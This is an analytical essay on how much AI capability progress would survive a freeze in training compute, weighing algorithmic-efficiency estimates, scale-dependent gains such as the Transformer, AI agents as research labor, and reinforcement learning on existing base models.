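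Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 would have paid for about 40 runs of 10^26 operations at roughly $220 million each, and it released far fewer models than that. The disclosure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic spends little on compute. A developer could keep every run below 10^26 operations and still be in serious trouble if it could no longer pay for experiments or for serving customers.

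### What a compute freeze would leave

With an estimate of efficiency growth, it is easy to work out roughly how much progress would survive if training compute stopped growing. Assume that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Since E = A × C, the pace of progress is proportional to

ln(yearly growth in A) + ln(yearly growth in C)

Take compute growing 5-fold a year and efficiency 6-fold. Effective compute then grows 30-fold a year. In a freeze, compute stays where it is and its growth factor is 1, so the second term is zero. The share of the old pace that remains is

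ln 6 ÷ (ln 5 + ln 6) = 1.79 ÷ 3.40, or about 53%.

If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, the share is 1.10 ÷ 2.71, or about 41%. Doubling the growth estimate to 6-fold adds only 12 percentage points, so whether the true figure is three or six matters less here than one might expect.

It is tempting to put MIRI's 60-fold into the same formula, which gives 72%. But that figure describes followers, not the frontier.

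On the Rosetta Stone scale, progress at 53% of the old pace would advance the frontier by about 0.29 units a year instead of 0.55, and a step like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take almost two years. Ho and colleagues also relate their scale to the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. On the old trend, that length doubled about every four months. In a frozen industry, at 53% of the pace, it would double about every eight months, which people in most other fields would still consider very fast improvement.

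The gap would keep widening, though. After three years of a freeze, efficiency alone would have raised effective compute 216-fold, an increase the industry would have reached in about 19 months at the old pace.

Most versions of a capital tightening would also be milder than a complete freeze in compute. With flat spending and better chips, compute would still grow about 1.5-fold a year, and sixfold efficiency growth would preserve about 65% of the pace. The result also depends on how past growth splits between compute and efficiency. If outside estimates have overstated recent compute in the way described above, compute grew about 3.5-fold a year and efficiency almost 9-fold, and a complete freeze would preserve 63% of the pace.

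All of these figures assume that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate after compute stopped growing. The fits can't show whether it would, because they use data from years when compute grew almost without interruption. The assumption could fail if a freeze also cut the experiments that produce new methods, or if some of the measured gain is scale-dependent, as in Davidson's example. If half of the sixfold gain, measured in logarithms, depended on growing compute in one of these ways, a freeze would leave about 26% of the old pace.

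## Whether efficiency gains need ever larger training runs

The sixfold estimate can't show how fast efficiency would improve if compute stayed fixed, because Ho and colleagues assume better methods add the same amount of capability at every level of compute. They leave for future work the possibility that better methods add more in larger training runs.

### Taking a Transformer apart

The MIT group looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all language models today use the Transformer, a 2017 design that compares each piece of text directly with the pieces before it. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text in order and keeps a running memory. Developers have since changed many of the Transformer's parts.

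Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They replaced one part at a time, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Part | Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range | applied before each main step instead of after | 1.87-fold |
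| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67-fold |
| Position encoding, which marks word order | rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function, a simple curve applied inside the network | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each adjustment | any of three common ones | under 1.05-fold |

Multiplying the individual gains together, including the switch from the LSTM, gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. The group compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than a Model T did, so the test would exaggerate the contribution of better engines. Combining separate improvements may overstate the total in the same way.

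Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from the literature for three changes they could not easily test: mixture of experts (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into pieces (1.6-fold). These brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with compute

The group then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

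loss − 1.9 = k × C^(−a)

C is training compute, k is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. When the Transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to match it. Each tenfold increase therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

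Most other changes did not behave like this. Reverting four of the modern Transformer's newer parts left its exponent almost unchanged, at 0.089.

The other scale-dependent change corrected the advice on how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow together, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. At large scales, following the older advice wastes more compute as runs get larger. The MIT group calculated that the correction produced a 3.7-fold efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute.

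At about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the reconstruction gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to the Transformer, 3.7-fold from Chinchilla scaling and 2.6-fold from everything else. Multiplied together, these make about 3,360-fold, and the 22,000-fold figure is still 6.5 times larger. The Transformer and Chinchilla gains, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the reconstructed gain when measured in logarithms, the natural measure because the gains multiply.

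But freezing compute would have removed much less than 88% of the gain. A developer whose compute froze in 2017 would have kept the 77-fold advantage of switching to a Transformer and missed only the growth in that advantage. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that growth at about 63% a year on the historical trend in compute, or roughly 19-fold over six years. On the same logarithmic scale, this loss is a little over a third of the 3,360-fold gain.

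The 63% also depends on comparing every model with an LSTM, which is not a useful baseline for a developer deciding what to do in 2027. The same sequence of mixture-of-experts models has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer.

These numbers are uncertain. The group ran its final experiments in three days on eight older Nvidia chips, then extended the fitted curves by four or five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version, called the extrapolation heroic and noted that scale-dependence might itself vary with scale. Even when the curves are made to match the loss measured at 10^16 operations, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale up.

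The experiments cover no methods from after 2023 and no RL or other training after pretraining. I trust the finding that Transformers scale better than LSTMs, but I put much less weight on the size of the gap at the frontier. Neither result shows how this year's methods scale compared with last year's.

### Advances that small experiments would miss

A developer in a freeze would also have to discover new methods, and some of them may look useless in small tests. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a survey by the University of Chicago's XLab of how common such methods are. The team reviewed successive models in well-documented families, including GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek. They called an advance compute-independent if it helps small models and keeps helping as models grow, and compute-dependent if it helps only with a lot of compute and may hurt performance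 when compute is low.

The team also tested several advances on a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, cut down to 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances together gave a 3.5-fold gain. According to the survey, compute-dependent advances gave gains of 10- to 50-fold or more at large scale, and Josephson suggests that they account for perhaps 99% of the historical total.

Most of that 99% comes from the Transformer and its derivatives, and the MIT results suggest that the team misclassified the Transformer. In the MIT experiments, it was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM (about six times without the later improvements) at around 10^15 operations, a tiny amount of compute. By the survey's definition, an advance that helps at small scale and helps more at large scale is compute-independent. Researchers would not have needed an enormous training run to notice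 the Transformer's advantage.

Multi-query attention, another of the survey's examples, saves memory, which matters more in larger models, but the team estimates that it saves no training compute. The team based its classification mostly on published papers, without tests at several scales, and did not cover RL. So the survey gives only weak evidence that small experiments miss the best ideas.

Davidson had argued before the survey that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to show whether a method will work at scale. This is a good argument that companies with a lot of compute have an advantage, but a weaker argument that freezing compute would stop discovery, because a company with frozen compute could still run experiments of that size.

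### A model with a ceiling

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a deliberately extreme model to show what strong scale-dependence would do. In their notation C is capability, T is training compute and A is still algorithmic efficiency. The usual assumption is C = A × T. The extreme version is

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better methods raise capability until A reaches T. After that they do nothing until the developer gets more compute. With small numbers in arbitrary units:

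| Situation | A | T | Usual model, A × T | Extreme model, min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Better methods | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Much better methods, compute frozen | 40 | 10 | 400 | 100 |
| Compute doubles | 40 | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| Compute doubles again | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

If T stays at 10, capability never exceeds 100, however good the methods get. When compute doubles, capability quadruples, because the developer can now use methods it already had. Something a little like this may have happened at OpenAI, if gw is right about why its loss fell suddenly.

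On this model, a capital shortage would delay progress, and some of the delayed progress would come quickly once funding returned. But that catch-up requires researchers to keep inventing methods during the shortage that they can neither use nor properly test, which seems unlikely if the shortage is long.

Cunningham and colleagues write that the MIT work shows "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong, which I think is too strong given the length of the extrapolation. They also offer another explanation for the same evidence, that researchers found methods that favor large scale because compute was growing. Economists call this directed technical change. A developer who expects several times more compute next year has good reason to look for methods that will work well in a larger run, and much less reason to make a run of fixed size more efficient. If compute stopped growing for a long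 time, those incentives would reverse. Cunningham and colleagues point out that academic labs, which have little compute, already focus on fixed-size efficiency to some extent.

Epoch AI asks why nobody has found large gains at fixed compute, if they exist. On this reading, the people with the most resources may not have been looking. However, academics have had good reason to look, because they have been short of compute for years, and the scale-independent gains that the MIT group measured are still modest.

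Researchers may still find more efficiency gains at the scale of today's largest training runs. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes a new set of useful methods available, which researchers then gradually discover. If training runs stopped growing, most of the newest set would still be undiscovered. Those methods could support several years of progress, but nobody knows how much there is to find at any scale.

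### Measuring every few months

Davidson uses invented numbers to illustrate the case for a small effect. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10^26 operations, so the company records an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times.

To remove the effect of the larger run, the company would also train a "downscaled" model, using 2026 methods but only 10^25 operations. If 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match it, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

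The correction is fairly small because both sets of methods are recent. The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM doesn't affect the comparison, since neither model is an LSTM. Comparing methods every few months would shrink the distortion further. Even if one year's methods improved scaling as much as the move from the LSTM to the Transformer did, which would be extraordinary, the MIT curves suggest that tripling compute would inflate the measured gain by a factor of only about 1.5.

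Davidson asks whether AI systems could improve AI software so fast that progress accelerates without more chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Even a small correction matters when capital tightens. In the example, effective compute, measured against 2025 methods, grows tenfold in a year. In a freeze it would grow 2.5-fold, so progress would continue at ln 2.5 ÷ ln 10, or about 40%, of that pace. The uncorrected gain of 3.3-fold would give 52%.

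The argument doesn't hold for public estimates made in other ways. The threefold estimate covers 2012 to 2023, which includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. In the worst case, that estimate includes all of the 63% yearly growth in the Transformer's advantage. Efficiency at fixed compute would then have grown only about 1.8-fold a year, and the share of progress that would continue under a freeze would fall from 41% to about 23%.

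### What counts as algorithmic progress

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that better learning algorithms account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training language models, credits the core learning method with one very large gain, from the well-tuned Transformer, and perhaps a further tenfold gain since 2018. That later gain is about 30% a year. If nothing else improved in a freeze, progress would continue at only about 8% of the old pace, assuming that pace was fivefold growth in compute and sixfold growth in efficiency each year.

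But Byrnes lists other improvements: better data, methods that let models handle longer texts, engineering work for particular chips, and changes such as RL that are hard to express as efficiency. The engineering gains have a ceiling and are easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization falls from 60% to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold gain from better methods. An outsider would see constant utilization and more compute, so adding the engineers' gain to the growth in compute would count the same progress twice.

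Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a small open model from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, about 600 times the $73 it cost to train nanochat seven years later. Byrnes roughly breaks this down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report faster progress over roughly the same period, with better algorithms cutting the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

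These figures deserve more attention in this debate because they compare one small Transformer with another, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor the growth of training runs can have inflated them. If compute had been growing fivefold a year, and efficiency at the frontier grew at the same rates on fixed compute, a compute freeze would slow progress to roughly 30% to 35% of its old pace. However, researchers have tuned GPT-2-sized models very heavily, and nobody knows whether the same rates hold for runs many thousands of times larger.

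Byrnes's categories matter less to a developer short of money than to someone studying algorithms. An eightfold gain from better data is as useful as an eightfold gain from a better optimizer, if the developer can afford the data. The benefit of better data may also depend on scale. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering training text helps when compute is scarce but does harm with enough compute.

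### When compute pays for the methods

The estimates so far treat efficiency as improving on its own, at a rate that researchers then correct for scale. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the growth of efficiency depend on compute for experiments, here called X:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as methods improve. If X grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X. If compute for training and for experiments grow together, the overall pace of progress becomes proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving that rate would halve the pace.

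In a freeze, efficiency would keep rising, but ideas would get harder to find, so the percentage gain would shrink each year and eventually approach zero.

That version leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the pace by about 45% instead of 50%. The relation is linear, so stopping compute growth entirely would cut the pace by about 90%. If flat spending still let compute grow 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the pace would eventually fall to about a third of its old level. It was 65% of the old level when efficiency was assumed to grow sixfold a year regardless of compute.

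Whitfill and colleagues get these low figures by assuming that experiments drive efficiency and that only staff can make up for running fewer of them. They estimate that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. If that growth continued regardless of compute, a freeze would leave 44% of the pace, and the assumption about experiments alone lowers this to 10%. The model explicitly excludes the possibility that AI systems working as researchers could also make up for fewer experiments.

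There is little evidence for that assumption. Whitfill and colleagues checked two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that the length of task a model could complete rose fairly regularly with its training compute. This supports their account of how compute affects a finished model, but doesn't test whether experiments produce better methods. The historical record can't be used to test that either, because compute and efficiency grew together.

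They also apply the model to OpenAI's spending plans as reported in 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models that succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a month then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is about seven years. These dates are based on a trend in which task length doubled every seven months, so they may be too late if the faster recent trend continues.

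### Measurements that would settle it

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion would occur, more than all the other inputs combined. The model sets aside limits on training compute, so it requires an estimate of how fast efficiency would grow with compute held fixed. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) notes that most of the relevant data is inside AI companies.

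The most useful publication would still be a comparison of this year's methods with last year's at, for example, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations. If the gain grew with compute, the slope would show how much to correct the freeze calculation. If the new methods did worse than the old ones at the smallest scale, researchers with small budgets would probably have rejected them. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $22 million at the prices used earlier, so even a frontier developer that doesn't have these numbers could afford to get them.

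The comparison should test both sets of methods on the same data, then test each set on data from its own year, to separate better algorithms from better data. It should also include RL and scores on real tasks, because a method can barely lower pretraining loss and still make a model much more useful.

A comparison like this would not show whether researchers could keep finding new methods without more compute. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much compute they used to train models released since 2024, and how much of their research spending goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI systems that do research. Figures for several years would show whether efficiency grows faster when a company runs more experiments.

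If gw's account is right, OpenAI's records from its two years without larger pretraining runs would be especially valuable, because they could show how much the new methods helped at the old scale.

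## Whether AI researchers can make up for fewer experiments

A developer whose compute is frozen could still add research labor, and AI systems now supply a growing part of it. The forecast that a freeze would slow progress to 10% of its old pace counts only human researchers, whose number grows 1.6-fold a year. If research labor grew tenfold a year, the same linear relation would preserve about half of the old pace. Whether AI can preserve that much depends on how much research labor it adds and how much that labor contributes when the number of experiments stays the same.

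### Ten times the labor, the same chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a buyer changes the ratio between two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, they are used in fixed proportions, such as one driver per truck.

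In a common formula for this,

R = (½ × L^r + ½ × X^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

L is research labor, X is compute for experiments and R is research output. All three start at 1, and the halves assume that labor and experiments matter equally. (At an elasticity of exactly 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × X, and at 0 it becomes the smaller of L and X.)

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor | Labor needed to offset half as many experiments |
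|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | no amount is enough |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit | 2 times |
| 2 | 4.3 | no limit | 1.7 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments is 2, a developer that lost half its experiments could recover by adding a moderate amount of labor, but if it is 0.5, the developer could not recover even with a million brilliant researchers.

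### One history, two elasticities

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the real elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They looked at how leading developers changed their mix of researchers and compute as the relative price of the two changed. They fitted the data in two ways, and found that researchers and compute were substitutes in the first and complements in the second.

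The first fit measures compute as plain computation, and the second measures it as the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that it could run. An example with invented numbers shows why this difference matters. Suppose the price of computation falls to a quarter, wages stay the same, and developers end up with 16 times as much compute per researcher. The relative price has changed by a factor of 4 and the ratio of compute to researchers by a factor of 16, or 4 squared, so the elasticity is 2.

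If frontier training runs also grew 16-fold over the same years, and researchers learn only from experiments about as large as those runs, then each experiment costs four times as much as before. Developers still run the same number of experiments per researcher despite the higher price, so the elasticity is 0.

The right count depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at the frontier, which is also the question in the dispute over scale-dependent improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive partly for this reason. They suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of labor and compute, which would be expensive, or surveying research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would cost almost nothing, but managers may be poor judges of a situation they have never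 been in.

### Where the research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that experiments took about nine tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, if synthetic data and unreleased models count as experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models.

AI researchers are a very small part of the 2024 estimate, but they have since come to use a substantial amount of compute. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figure for the share itself.

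AI researchers could supply the labor in the table without salaries, but they need chips that could otherwise run experiments. A developer that moved half its experimental compute to AI researchers would run half as many experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, its output would fall no matter how good the AI researchers were.

An episode in August 2026 suggests that OpenAI's researchers already had more experiments to run than chips to run them on. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. The next week, the number of chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. If researchers had been short of ideas, more of those chips would have stood idle. The replacement experiments may have been less valuable, however.

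### METR's three months at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI is speeding up research at a frontier developer. METR took no payment for the study and had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

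It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Since October 2025, their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score based on the Rosetta Stone method, have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

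METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

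If compute still grew fivefold a year and the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, efficiency must now be growing about 130-fold a year instead of sixfold. By the earlier freeze calculation, freezing compute would then leave 75% of the new pace, which is faster than the old pace with growing compute. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, efficiency would be growing about 23-fold a year, and a freeze would leave 66% of the new pace.

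A 130-fold gain in efficiency is hard to believe. Some of the rise in the index probably comes from things that aren't in the formula, such as longer reasoning. Both percentages also rest on the assumption that AI researchers would be just as productive if compute for experiments stopped growing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But METR did not observe researchers working with fewer experiments, and a shortage of experiments would be hard to detect at a company whose compute spending has been growing fourfold a year.

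### Agents that ask for more experiments

According to figures published by OpenAI, its coding agents ran for fewer hours in total than its human researchers worked until June 2026. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a human worked, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that median spending had reached $2,400 a day by October. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day. At $2 per chip-hour, $2,400 would rent 50 H100s for a day, although OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its list prices.

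According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this spending has recently doubled about every month. Another year at that rate would bring the median researcher's spending to almost $10 million a day, so the growth will have to slow soon whatever happens in the capital markets.

In October, AI agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. In the six months to July, more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

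Meanwhile, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI attributes some of this to growing compute. But agents also make experiments easier to write and launch, so researchers want to run more experiments. Agents therefore look more like a complement to compute than a substitute for it, and OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

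Similar limits may apply within the labor itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose that half of an engineer's time had gone to code and that every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work. Then even if writing code took no time, an engineer could produce only twice as much of it, a point raised in a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR. Since the increase was eightfold, either people can substitute code for other work to some extent or much of the new code isn't worth much. Anthropic says that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that some of the work would never have happened without AI.

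Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and fixing that would probably require large experiments.

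### Choosing experiments better

AI could also save compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this on eight research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data and training small language models. The model proposes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it on a single H100, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and time limits.

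A model's compute multiplier compares its use of chip time with that of the best expert attempt on each task. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and GPT-4 averaged 0.03. Among the best models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

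If the 2.3-fold gain held across a whole research program, a developer that had relied on human judgment could lose more than half its experimental compute and still learn as much. Frontier developers already use these models, though, so their current pace probably includes some of this gain.

The tasks also suit AI researchers better than most research does, because they have quick, clear scores and experiments that fit on one chip. Frontier researchers often have to invent their own measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

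Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores with the experts', regardless of the compute used. On this measure, the best models' results relative to the experts doubled only every 14.6 months, with no significant change in December 2025. The recent acceleration is therefore in reaching a known standard with less compute rather than in exceeding it, which resembles catch-up progress more than frontier progress.

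None of the 540 labeled submissions from the models contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The experts mostly combined known methods, which may be what most research involves when a researcher has only 40 hours on one chip.

An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Chip time accounts for at most $100 of the $282, so the AI agents cost more than the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also made Opus 5.0 think for longer while its experiments ran. It became 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain, and the total cost rose by 53%. Saving about a quarter of $100 in chip time doesn't justify that increase, but the extra thinking would be worth its cost in an experiment on thousands of chips if it helped as much.

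### Acceleration on fixed hardware

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the most ambitious argument for AI labor. In its scenario, AI systems can do every part of AI research while hardware stays constant, which is close to a compute freeze.

1. On existing chips, a developer could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human AI researchers.
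2. Those researchers would improve AI software, so the same chips could run more and better researchers.
3. Ideas would get harder to find, which would slow the process down.
4. But AI software has historically improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, so each doubling of research effort has bought more than one doubling of efficiency.
5. The gains would therefore outrun the diminishing returns, and progress would accelerate.

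The fourth step is vulnerable because it measures all research effort by the number of human researchers, even though compute for experiments was also growing. If that growth caused some of the progress, more labor alone would produce less progress than the record suggests, and the process might slow down instead.

Forethought accepts that fixed compute would limit the number of experiments, and that training each new generation of models could take months. It expects better methods to ease both problems by reducing the compute that experiments and training runs need. Anthropic's tests offer some support for this. The company regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speedup. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. But developers have already tuned their large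 training runs carefully, so they can't expect anything close to a 52-fold speedup there. Reducing the compute needed for small experiments also doesn't help with methods that researchers can only test at large scale.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for progress to accelerate without more human labor or compute, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by roughly 15%. They assume that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort and that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

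They then compare this with experience at Anthropic, whose staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. That is about 9% per point, below the threshold. Anthropic suspects that such reports are somewhat too high, and if productivity had only doubled, the gain would be about 4% per point. But recent models have probably added more per point than earlier ones, so the average over 16 points probably understates the recent gain.

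Jaffe and Sherburn add the benefit of better-chosen experiments to this calculation. In their tests, the compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, or grown about 15% per point. If that carried over to frontier research and AI directed all of it, with no spending on human researchers, progress would sustain itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If human researchers still accounted for a third of research spending, progress would sustain itself only under the more favorable assumptions, and not at all if experiments accounted for more than about 30% of spending.

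Frontier developers probably still spend too large a share of their research budgets on experiments for AI researchers to offset a compute freeze fully. If Anthropic divided its R&D compute in 2025 as OpenAI did in 2024, experiments took at least half of its research spending. At that share, AI researchers would reduce the effect of a freeze, perhaps by a lot, but progress would still slow as the freeze went on.

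## Reinforcement learning on models that already exist

In a compute freeze, a developer would still have the base models it had already trained. RL can improve them without another pretraining run, and in 2024 and 2025 it did so very cheaply. Whether RL could sustain progress while capital was tight depends on how much it can improve a single base model and how much it costs now that developers do so much of it.

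### Attempts, scores and adjustments

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning in which the model practices on tasks that a program can score, such as math problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure.

1. The training process selects a batch of problems, 48 in this case.
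2. The model attempts each problem 16 times. Its choice of words is partly random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program scores every attempt, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training process compares each score with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below.
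5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the above-average attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely.
6. The adjusted model attempts the next batch.

RL doesn't need written solutions for the model to imitate, but the model has to succeed occasionally. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16, while one that solves it once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1 in 600 chance. The quality of the base model therefore limits which problems RL can start on.

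A developer can run RL on the same base model several times, and each run can use far less compute than pretraining did. RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early and well-documented case, used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues.

### Equal loss, higher scores

The strongest evidence that RL can raise capability without a better base model comes from the figures Kaplan published in December 2026. Pretraining loss measures only the base model, so RL can't affect it. 机器之心 reports these losses, along with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

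| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Only losses from the same company are comparable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of the gain to RL.

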